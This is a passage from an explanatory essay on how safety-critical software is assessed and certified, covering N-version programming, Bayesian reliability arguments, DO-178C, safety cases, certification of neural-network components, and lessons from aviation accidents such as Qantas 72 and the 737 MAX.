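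In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

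Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers.

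Programs can fail together more often than independence predicts even if their programmers don't copy each other. If one input in 1,000 is hard, and every program has a 50 percent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one, then each program fails on one input in 2,000. Two programs would fail together on one input in 4 million if their failures were independent. But because the same inputs are hard for both, they fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or one input in 4,000.

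Knight and Leveson warned that their result applied to a single problem, and their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Daniels and Tudor cite Hatton, who analyzed the same data and found that a vote among three programs reduced failures by a factor of five to nine on average. That is a worthwhile gain, but far smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently.

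Even a better experiment could not show that programs fail independently enough for an airliner. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence would make joint failures about as rare as one in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, yet the system would fail about a thousand times as often as the engineers believed. An experiment can disprove independence, but confirming it at this level would take as long as testing the whole system.

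N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models have made programs cheap to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. Programs written by the same model may well share more mistakes than programs written by students at two universities, so these experiments need to measure how often the versions fail together.

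### The probability of perfection

The methods so far all try to estimate how often a program fails. Bertolino and Strigini suggest also asking how likely it is to have no dangerous faults at all. They call this the probability of perfection, and count a program as perfect only if it meets the real requirements as well as the written ones. Let $p$ be this probability, and suppose that a faulty program fails dangerously on each flight with probability $\theta$. The chance of $n$ flights without a dangerous failure is then

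$$P(n) = p + (1-p)(1-\theta)^n \ \ge\ p.$$

A program without faults never fails, so if $p$ is the probability that a program has no faults, its chance of a failure-free life is at least $p$. Bertolino and Strigini consider an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights in 30 years. If its software fails dangerously once in ten million flights, it has a 70 percent chance of completing all 3.6 million flights without a dangerous failure. Testing would take 30 million flights to support even that failure rate at 95 percent confidence. But if a 90 percent belief that the software has no dangerous fault is justified before the first flight, the chance that it never fails dangerously is at least 90 percent.

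Rushby points out that if regulators approved ten aircraft types with 90 percent confidence that each one's software was free of faults, they should expect one to have faults. They also couldn't infer from that confidence how bad a faulty program would be. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission, although its makers had aimed for very high reliability. Bertolino and Strigini say a single realistic test would have revealed the fault.

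### Adding tests to the belief

A clean test record and prior confidence that a program has no dangerous fault justify much more trust together than either does alone. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a program has no such fault, and it then runs for $r$ hours without failing. We don't know how often it would fail if it were faulty, so we can assume the failure rate that makes its predicted reliability lowest. This method is called *conservative Bayesian inference*, and Rushby credits the theory behind it to Strigini and colleagues at City University in London.

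Let $u$ be the chance that a faulty program would pass the test. Its chance of surviving both the test and another $r$ hours is $u^2$. The chance that our program survives the next $r$ hours, given that it has passed the test, is therefore

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1u^2}{0.9 + 0.1u}.$$

If $u$ is close to zero, the test would almost certainly have exposed a faulty program. If $u$ is close to one, even a faulty program will probably survive the next stretch. The chance of survival is lowest when $u$ is about 0.49, and even then it is 97 percent. The same test gave only 50 percent when every failure rate was assumed equally likely beforehand.

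This arithmetic is the basis for the gradual entry into service that Rushby describes. After 100,000 clean test hours, the next 100,000 have at least a 97 percent chance of being clean. If they are, the same holds for the next 200,000, and so on. It takes about 13 such doublings to get from 100,000 hours to a billion, and the chance that all of them are clean is at least 90 percent. If the initial belief in perfection is only 50 percent, each doubling has at least an 83 percent chance of being clean.

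Some systems are too complicated for anyone to believe they are perfect. Bishop and colleagues consider an engineer who is 99 percent sure that a system fails on less than one demand in 2,000 but can't say anything more. In the worst case, the remaining 1 percent is the chance that the system always fails. Before any testing, the engineer must therefore allow a chance of just over 1 percent that the system will fail on the next demand, which is about 20 times the claimed limit of one in 2,000.

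After only 50 successful demands, the chance falls to about one in 1,700, because the successes rule out a system that always fails. But no amount of testing will lower this cautious figure below one in 2,000, because the engineer never said how much better the system might be. If the engineer also gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults, enough testing can make the figure as low as anyone likes.

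### What could justify the belief

The result now depends on whether the initial belief is reasonable. Bertolino and Strigini think initial confidence above 90 percent is plausible for an extremely simple and thoroughly checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs yes or no. They would also consider it for a limited claim backed by a proof, for example that a program can never get stuck waiting for itself. For most other programs, even moderate confidence is very hard to justify.

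A proof can raise the probability of perfection, but not to 100 percent. Suppose a proof rules out every dangerous failure that its specification mentions. If the chance of a dangerous gap is 4 percent in the specification, 4 percent in the environment model and 2 percent in the trusted base, the probability of perfection is at least 90 percent. Assessors can then consider three possible mistakes rather than millions of flights, but they still have to justify their estimate for each mistake.

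The best defense would be a track record. Littlewood and Strigini treat each project that uses a given method as a trial that succeeds or fails. If all $n$ projects so far have succeeded, and we started with no idea how good the method was, the chance that the next will succeed is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

Eight successes in eight projects give a 90 percent probability that the next project will succeed, and reaching 99 percent takes 98 successes in a row. A project succeeds only if its product is ultra-reliable, which may take decades of service to establish. The estimate also requires the next project to resemble the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, and say that no convincing measure of similarity exists.

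Confidence in a learned component is harder to justify, because there is little to examine except the training data. Rushby would therefore rely on confidence in a simple monitor instead. If a network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its monitor has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, the expected rate for the pair is at most one failure in a million hours. The two figures can be multiplied because a monitor without faults catches the network's failures even on hard inputs. The failure rates of two programs in N-version programming can't be multiplied this way, because both programs may fail on the same hard input. For a car, though, a monitor that good would need reliable perception of its own.

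## Certification by process

No practical test can show that a flight computer's software fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators still regularly approve such software for airliners, relying mainly on evidence about the process used to specify, write and check it.

### From hazards to assurance levels

Engineers begin by listing the aircraft's functions, such as showing the pilot the pitch angle, and asking what would happen if each one stopped or gave a wrong result. They rate the worst credible effect, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously the team must develop the software. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) set out the usual scale in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*.

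| Worst effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |

A catastrophic failure would usually destroy the aircraft, while a minor one might give the crew slightly more work.

Engineers then divide the permitted probability among the parts. If a display goes dark only when two independent power supplies fail, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But this arithmetic covers only hardware. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Each program receives a level that determines how much work its developers must do to find and correct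 their mistakes, and nobody calculates whether Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini once paraphrased this position as requiring a very low failure probability and, because nobody can prove that a system achieves it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some readers called the paraphrase a caricature. It is harsh, but it identifies the step in the reasoning that no measurement supports.

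### What the developers must do

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It lists 71 objectives for Level A software, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. It has no legal force of its own, but regulators accept it as a way of meeting their rules, and almost everyone uses it.

Many of the objectives concern *tracing*. Developers must link every requirement to the code that implements it, the tests that check it and the results of those tests. They must also be able to trace any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. These links expose unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for.

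Developers write their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the program's structure those tests exercised. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the pilot has selected it and either the wheels are spinning or the aircraft's weight is on them. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement, and one landing on which the program allows reverse thrust might be enough. At Level B, the decision must also come out both ways, so the developers need a test in which the program refuses. At Level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four tests do this:

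| Pilot selects reverse | Wheels spinning | Weight on wheels | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |

For example, the top two rows differ only in the pilot's selection, so that selection must have caused the change. Engineers call this rule *modified condition/decision coverage*. It requires at least 11 tests for a decision with ten conditions, compared with 1,024 to try every combination.

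If the tests don't run some of the code, the developers have to find out whether they missed a test, missed a requirement or wrote code that should not be there. They can't detect a wrong requirement by measuring coverage. If reverse thrust should require both spinning wheels and weight on them, all four tests will still pass, because the people who wrote them took the expected results from the faulty requirement.

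DO-178C also requires independent checks. Someone other than an item's developer must verify it for 30 of the objectives at Level A, but for only five at Level C. The regulator, or someone acting for it, typically audits the project in four stages, from the plans to the finished software.

### What a proof may replace

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, describes when developers may use formal methods in place of some of this work. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the method must never report that a property holds when it might not, and developers must state and justify every assumption.

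Under those conditions, a proof can replace some reviews and many tests, especially tests of small units of code against detailed requirements. This provision covers Airbus's unit proofs. Where proofs replace tests, there is no test coverage to measure, so the developers must instead show that they have proved each requirement for all the conditions it covers, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or unused code. A proof about the source code counts toward the program that runs only if the developers also show that the compiler preserved the proved property.

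Hazard analysis and some tests on the target computer always remain necessary, so a proof under DO-333 mostly strengthens the link between detailed requirements and code.

### How software became reliable without proof

In the 1970s Tony Hoare and others expected unreliable components to limit the size of software. By 1996 this had not happened, although hardly anyone was proving programs correct. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Hoare concluded that programmers had succeeded by using the same methods as other engineers.

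In design reviews, designers had to convince experienced colleagues that their decisions were right before a project could move to its next phase. It was less obvious why testing should work, because a test can reveal a bug but can't show that none remain. Hoare explains it by comparison with factories, where a test of one product is really a test of the production line. If a team plans severe tests before writing any code, and the code passes them the first time, this is evidence that the team works well, and therefore some evidence that the code will behave correctly on inputs nobody tried. If a test fails, the team should correct both the error and the way of working that let it through.

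When a bug appears, most programmers just fix it. Hoare compares this to controlling mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite, which ought to be hopeless. He suggests it works because some software bugs cause failures at once, but far more hardly ever do. In a mature system, a typical remaining bug might not recur for 5,000 years. If users still report 100 new bugs a year, there must be about half a million in the code, and fixing every reported bug for a thousand years would remove only a fifth of them.

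This is less reassuring for an aircraft than for a telephone exchange. A bug that appears once in 5,000 years of operation appears about once every 44 million hours. If its effect were catastrophic, that bug alone would exceed the one-in-a-billion limit by a factor of more than 20.

Hoare also credits over-engineering. Programmers write code for cases that should never arise, and have each part of a program check the data it receives from the others. In one kind of system, programs that looked for implausible records and reset them to safe values increased the average time between crashes from hours to months. Losing an occasional call this way is acceptable in a telephone exchange, but Hoare would not recommend the method for air traffic control. He also notes that safety measures have themselves caused disasters.

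Rushby's *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* describes a May 1997 incident in which the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a violent upset. The aircraft was actually rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but the electronics treated this rate as implausible and reset, so the pilots lost their instruments when they most needed them.

Hoare gives proof a small direct role in all this but a large indirect one, because programmers who had never written a proof were using ideas that came from research on proof. Early programmers used jumps that could send a program from any line to any other. Researchers who reasoned formally about programs found that proofs were much simpler without jumps, and a theorem showed that programmers could always do without them. IBM's managers needed that theorem before they would make jump-free programming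 company policy. Data types, which let a compiler reject a program that puts a name where a number belongs, also owe much to logic. For the future, Hoare recommends formal methods for the parts of large systems where rare timing or recovery errors can escape testing for years.

His evidence was mostly the judgment of programmers and managers at companies such as IBM, and he presented the two populations of bugs as a conjecture for others to test. He was explaining how ordinary large software became good enough, so his account doesn't settle whether the stricter process used for aircraft achieves its aim.

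### Two tests of the record

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, state that no recorded airliner crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. They offer aviation as a model for regulating AI. Two well-known cases show how much their claim depends on the definition of "failure".

On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising off Western Australia when it twice pitched suddenly nose-down. More than 100 people were injured, some seriously, as unrestrained passengers and crew hit the ceiling. One of the aircraft's three air data units had been sending brief false spikes in the angle of attack. When the flight control computers detected a spike, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, they could accept it as real. On this flight they did, and they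 pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were close to stalling.

The pilots landed safely, so Qantas 72 does not contradict the claim about crashes, but it does show that flight control software developed to the highest standard can endanger an aircraft through a mistake in its design. Investigators knew of no other such event in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and the closely related A340s. The mistake was the kind Hoare compared to a gentle mosquito, one that rarely does harm. That rate is roughly consistent with the rules, which allow one hazardous failure in 10 million hours, though a single event is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

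This is also a case where proof could have helped. Engineers could have specified that no single faulty unit may cause a large pitch-down, and modelled a faulty unit as able to send any values at any times. A model checker would then probably have found the 1.2-second pattern, since model checkers are best at finding awkward sequences. Conventional tests would have found it only if someone had thought to try spikes with that spacing.

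Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed its handling at high angles of attack. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On both flights that sensor read far too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

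In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the MCAS software followed its specification. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and counter it within seconds. The simulator tests behind this assumption moved the stabilizer but did not reproduce the false sensor reading, which in the accidents also set off a stall warning and other alerts. During development, Boeing had also increased the distance MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

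The rating determines how much protection a function needs, so one wrong assumption about pilots weakened all the decisions that followed from it, including the reliance on a single sensor. Neither more thorough testing of the code against its requirements nor a proof that the code met them would have helped. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed the requirements so that MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls.

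Levy and Perl's claim is therefore true if "failure" means only a departure from the specification. Passengers have every reason to prefer a broader definition that also includes software flying an airworthy aircraft into the ground while following its specification, and under that definition the claim is false.

Airliners have flown a great many hours on certified code, and investigators would have noticed if programming errors were causing crashes with any frequency. So the whole system of development, backup equipment and pilots keeps crashes from coding mistakes rare. We can't tell how much DO-178C contributes, because no comparable fleet flies with software developed some other way.

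Levy and Perl also cite aviation as evidence that regulators can set verifiable numerical limits for very complex systems, but aviation regulators have never set such limits for the software itself.

### Effort is not a result

Littlewood and Strigini object that standards of this kind prescribe more good practice as the danger rises, with little hard evidence that the practices work. Good practice is sensible but doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable product. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508, a similar standard for industrial equipment, could not agree on what reliability they could claim by following it. They also point out that these practices are evidence for the probability that a program has no dangerous faults (the "probability of perfection"), although standards often pair them with a failure rate instead.

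The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) challenges the analogy between software development and manufacturing. Sampling a factory's output is informative because the production line makes the same product repeatedly. A software team rarely makes the same thing twice, so success with one program is weak evidence about the next, and even an organization with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

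Hoare and the committee disagree about how strongly a good record supports trust in a new product. Hoare's inference is much more plausible when an experienced team writes its fifth flight control program for a similar aircraft than when the team or the kind of product is new. MCAS came from a highly experienced manufacturer, but its most dangerous flaw was in an assumption about people, and a record of good coding is little evidence that such assumptions are correct.

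The committee proposed requiring explicit claims, evidence and expertise. Developers would state exactly which properties users can rely on, how strongly, and under what assumptions about the system's environment. They would support each claim with evidence, explaining how the tests relate to it and using analysis to cover what the tests do not. They could use any method, but would need the expertise to choose well. If they could not produce adequate evidence at a reasonable cost, they would have to simplify the system or not build it.

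Two of the committee's points read differently after the MAX crashes. It held that wrong or unstated assumptions about a system's surroundings cause far more failures than simple coding errors do, and often worse ones. It also said that if an aircraft's safety depends on pilots behaving in a certain way, the pilots are part of the system, and the evidence must include an estimate of how likely they are to do so.

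### Building a safety case

Engineers now pursue this approach mainly through safety cases, which the committee called dependability cases. They start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly with evidence. Many draw the case as a tree, using standard symbols for claims, arguments, assumptions and evidence. A simplified case for the original MCAS might have started with the claim "a false activation will not cause the loss of the aircraft" and supported it as follows.

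| Supporting claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| False readings from the sensor are rare | Service records for that type of sensor |
| Pilots will recognize a false activation and stop it in time | Simulator trials with ordinary airline crews and all the alarms sounding |
| The aircraft stays controllable until they do | Flight tests and analysis, including repeated activations |

The developers must also argue that these claims are enough to establish the top one. Writing the case this way makes the reliance on pilots obvious, and a reviewer can ask whether the crews in the trials heard the alarms. Rushby says that under DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, safety analysis reached only the upper levels of software requirements. Below that, developers aimed to show that the code matched its specification. A safety case would extend the hazard analysis further into the software's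 design.

But a safety case can be wrong, like any other argument. Boeing could have supported the claim about pilots by citing accepted guidance on how quickly pilots react, and a busy reviewer might have accepted it. Rushby warns that long arguments can look plausible and still contain flaws, and that there is no obvious way to judge whether a particular case is complete. Prescriptive standards at least set a minimum level of quality and preserve lessons from earlier projects. Rushby thinks they work well in conservative fields, while safety cases may suit fields where products change faster than committees can revise their rules.

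The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had produced a large document without seriously looking for reasons the aircraft might crash.

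Rushby proposes writing part of the argument in formal logic and having a program check it, so that the proof fails if the engineers have left out a necessary assumption. Experts can then spend their time judging whether the assumptions are believable. For MCAS, such a check could have forced someone to write down the assumption that "pilots respond within a few seconds", but people would still have had to find out whether it was true.

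### Learned components

Much of DO-178C does not fit a neural network. Durand and colleagues, most of whom worked for the autonomous flight company Xwing, point out that nobody can trace one of a network's millions of parameters to a requirement, because training sets them all from examples. They would treat the network as a closed box and measure its performance. Developers would specify the conditions in which it will operate, and a separate team would keep a set of test images that the developers never see. In their example, failing to detect a runway counts as a major failure with an allowed probability of 1 in 10,000 approaches. About 30,000 representative approaches without a failure would support that figure at 95 percent confidence. Testing that many is feasible because other equipment checks the network's output and the network doesn't control the aircraft directly.

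Pai expects regulators to require a failure probability for learned components as well as an assurance level, which would end software's exemption from failure-probability calculations. His example is a network that warns pilots taxiing toward "no entry" signs. An aircraft moving at 30 knots travels about 46 meters in the three seconds a pilot takes to react, and another 20 while braking. If the camera can pick out the sign from 85 meters away, the network has 19 meters, or about 1.2 seconds, to detect it, and examines 12 images in that time. The safety analysis allows it to miss about 2 signs in 10,000.

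The target is hard to meet because all 12 images show the same sign in the same light, so misses are not independent. If they were, and one detection were enough to trigger a warning, a network that missed the sign in half of all images would miss it in all 12 only once in 4,096 signs, which nearly meets the target. But if one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network never recognizes it, the system will miss at least 10 signs in 10,000, however well it handles the others. Separately written programs have the same problem when they fail on the same hard inputs.

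According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown that existing processes can accommodate learned components up to Level C for a few applications, including recognizing runway signs, but higher levels need new methods. EASA's general guidance for learned components in safety-critical systems calls for a W-shaped development process. The first V of the W covers collecting data, training the network and checking how well it generalizes. The second covers installing the trained network on the aircraft's computer and verifying it there.

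EASA sorts systems into three levels by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human supervision, and Level 3 systems may act with little or no human intervention at the time. EASA says it already applies its guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product. Turning the guidance into general rules is taking longer. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported the first proposal, which covers Levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released draft guidance that extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement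 learning.

The US FAA's 2024 roadmap proposes starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. The latter are much harder to certify because they may change after regulators approve them. The roadmap does not specify how a manufacturer can get a network approved.

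Both regulators are waiting for a standard that a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European industry bodies, has been preparing since 2019. SAE will publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft due on December 31, 2026, with further material on reinforcement learning due in mid-2027.

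The products closest to approval advise pilots rather than fly the aircraft. PilotEye, from the Swiss company Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne, uses cameras to look for other aircraft, birds and parachutes. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* reported in June 2025 that its developers were seeking approval at Level C, had completed two of the four audits and expected to finish that year. PilotEye was still in certification in October. EASA's AI program manager, Guillaume Soudain, later said that a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. It is unclear whether any of these products has been approved since.

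Level C is reasonable for PilotEye as long as pilots keep looking out of the window, because it only supplements their existing ways of avoiding traffic. The National Research Council warned that pilots can gradually come to depend on a tool that the hazard analysis treats as a convenience, such as a moving map. If pilots who fly with PilotEye begin to scan the sky less carefully, a glider that it misses becomes more dangerous than the hazard analysis assumed, and Level C may no longer be enough. As with MCAS, the rating depends on what pilots actually do, so someone has to keep monitoring them after the product enters service.

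## How airliners became safe, and why reactors differ

Regulators keep monitoring an aircraft type after they approve it, and much of the case for trusting airliners comes from what they have seen. In 1929, American airlines crashed about once every million miles, a distance a modern jet covers in less than a year. In 2025, the world's commercial aircraft made 38.7 million flights and had eight fatal accidents, according to the airlines' trade association (IATA, 2026).

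### Counting accidents

Accident rates per mile are a poor way to compare airlines, because most of the danger is near the ground. In Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), landing takes up 1 percent of a typical 90-minute flight but accounts for 35 percent of fatal jet accidents from 2016 to 2025. Cruising takes up 57 percent of the flight and accounts for 10 percent of those accidents. An airline that doubled the length of its flights could nearly halve its accident rate per mile without making anyone safer. Most official figures are therefore per flight. IATA reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

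Passengers may care more about their own chance of dying, which also depends on how many people survive a crash. In research described in MIT News' *Study*, Arnold Barnett and colleagues calculate this risk per passenger boarding. The article also gives their figures for the decades in between.

| Period | Worldwide risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
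| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Totals also depend on definitions. For 2025, Boeing lists three fatal accidents and IATA lists eight. Four of IATA's eight involved turboprops, which Boeing doesn't count. The fifth accident missing from Boeing's list appears to be Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people. Boeing leaves it out because investigators have not yet assigned it a cause, and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) leaves it out for the same reason. Both companies apply this rule consistently, but it excludes the deadliest crash of the year from their accident rates.

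### Why the record is surprising

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues that reliability this high should be impossible to achieve with the methods engineers officially use.

To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, designers have to understand everything likely to happen to it in that time, including odd weather, slow corrosion and strange combinations of inputs. To reach 100,000 hours, they must also anticipate events ten times rarer. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls this the "march of nines", because each tenfold improvement adds a nine to a reliability figure like 99.99 percent. With each step, it becomes more likely that there is something important nobody has thought of.

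More testing time would not solve this problem, because nobody can design a test for a condition they don't know about.

Engineers calculate very low failure rates by adding backups and multiplying the parts' chances of failing, which is valid only if the parts fail independently. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, observes that engineers first used backups to make systems more reliable, then realized that this multiplication let them claim far higher reliability than they could measure in a laboratory.

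A Boeing 747 has four engines and can fly on one. The industry thought all four were so unlikely to fail together that it taught pilots to treat any sign of such a failure as an instrument fault. On June 24, 1982, a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four engines stopped within minutes. They restarted only after the aircraft had glided down out of the cloud. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems. The industry had considered it impossible to lose all three, which had separate pumps and fluid.

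A proof that a 747 always keeps at least one engine running would have relied on the same false assumption, that engines fail independently.

Backups also create problems. A device has to detect that a part has failed and switch to the spare. If that device had a backup, another device would have to choose between them. A spare that rarely operates can also fail without anyone noticing. In 1995 the FAA criticized the 737's rudder control for this reason.

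Downer calls crashes that result from such gaps *rational accidents*. They can happen even when nobody has been careless, because experts can have good reasons for a belief that turns out to be false.

Yet airliners seem to be about as reliable as the rules demand. Boeing's summary lists 31 fatal jet accidents from 2016 to 2025 and attributes five mainly to the failure of an engine, system or component. Those five include the Ethiopian 737 MAX crash. The regional totals imply that the Lion Air crash is in another category, so six is a fairer count. The fleet flew 78 million hours in 2025 and fewer in most earlier years, so the rate was roughly one such accident per 100 million hours. Engineers conventionally assume that about 100 failures could each destroy an aircraft. On that assumption, each failure caused a fatal accident about once in 10 billion hours on average.

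No manufacturer could have demonstrated this before its aircraft entered service. Boeing estimates that all the jets in its summary have flown just under 2 billion hours since 1959, less than the 3 billion failure-free hours that would support a one-in-a-billion claim for a single system.

Downer argues that manufacturers reached this reliability gradually, without being able to predict it. They calculated and tested what they could, then studied failures and close calls over decades of service and corrected what their models had missed. This process, which he calls *recursive practice*, depends on *design stability*, meaning that new aircraft stay close to old ones, because lessons from one design may not apply to a radically different one. Manufacturers therefore delayed or gave up new materials and technologies that promised large commercial advantages. Downer regards formal analysis and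 regulation as vital, but thinks they stop being useful well before a billion hours.

### The Comet and Concorde

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In the company's tests, a section of the cabin withstood about 18,000 pressure cycles before it cracked. In January 1954, a Comet that had made fewer than 1,300 flights broke up near Elba. The engineers had overestimated the cabin's life because they had earlier loaded the test section to twice its normal pressure to check its strength. That stretched the metal where the stress was highest and made it last far longer than the metal in an ordinary Comet.

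The Comet crashes show that an accident contributes little to safety until someone finds its cause. After the Elba crash, BOAC stopped flying its Comets and made dozens of changes based on guesses about what had gone wrong. It resumed flights in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples. Investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and pressurized the cabin repeatedly until it burst, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. They traced the Elba crash to fatigue cracks near the corner of an opening in the cabin roof. Manufacturers of later jets designed their cabins to resist fatigue and to stop cracks from spreading.

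Concorde was a more radical design and never had a large fleet. It made fewer than 100,000 flights in 27 years, about as many as the world's jets now make in a day. It had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal on the runway. A piece of burst tire struck the wing and ruptured a fuel tank, and the aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing 113 people. That one accident raised Concorde's rate from zero to more than ten fatal accidents per million flights, the worst of any airliner in service at the time. Neither rate was a good estimate of its risk, because Concorde had made so few flights.

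There was evidence besides the accident rate. French investigators counted 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tires on Concordes, and in six of them debris had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers changed the wheels and tires in response, but did not reinforce the tanks until after the crash. A small fleet can therefore provide useful warnings, though it provides fewer of them, and each is easier to treat as a special case.

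### How the industry learns

An international agreement, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, makes prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot impose them. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, can make a repair or restriction compulsory for every affected aircraft by issuing an airworthiness directive. Separating the two jobs lets investigators criticize the regulator.

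In practice, the system falls short of what the agreement requires. IATA found that countries had completed only 63 percent of the required reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023. The figure was 78 percent in North America and 19 percent in Africa.

Confidential reporting grew out of a missed warning. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington because its crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance, and all 92 people aboard died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. They have less reason to hide what happened because NASA cannot punish them and the FAA will usually not penalize someone who promptly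 reports an unintentional violation.

Accidents also changed how crews work together. In 1978 a United DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain concentrated on a landing gear problem and his crew failed to make him realize how little fuel remained. United began teaching captains to ask for information and junior officers to speak up, and this kind of training became standard in the 1980s. The captain of the DC-10 that lost its hydraulics in 1989 credited the training with helping his crew steer by varying the power of the two remaining engines. They reached a runway, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

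In the late 1990s, the US government and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which classifies past accidents, selects measures against the most dangerous kinds and tracks whether those measures work. CAST aimed to reduce the risk of death on US airlines by 80 percent within ten years, and reported an 83 percent reduction. That figure has no comparison group, and some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Barnett's estimate of the worldwide risk roughly halved between the decade before CAST started and the decade after.

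Data help only if someone looks for the right pattern. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Afterward, the safety board searched existing records and found that helicopters and airliners had come within about a mile of each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. These warnings far outnumbered Concorde's, but nobody had acted on them in time.

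### The A320 recall

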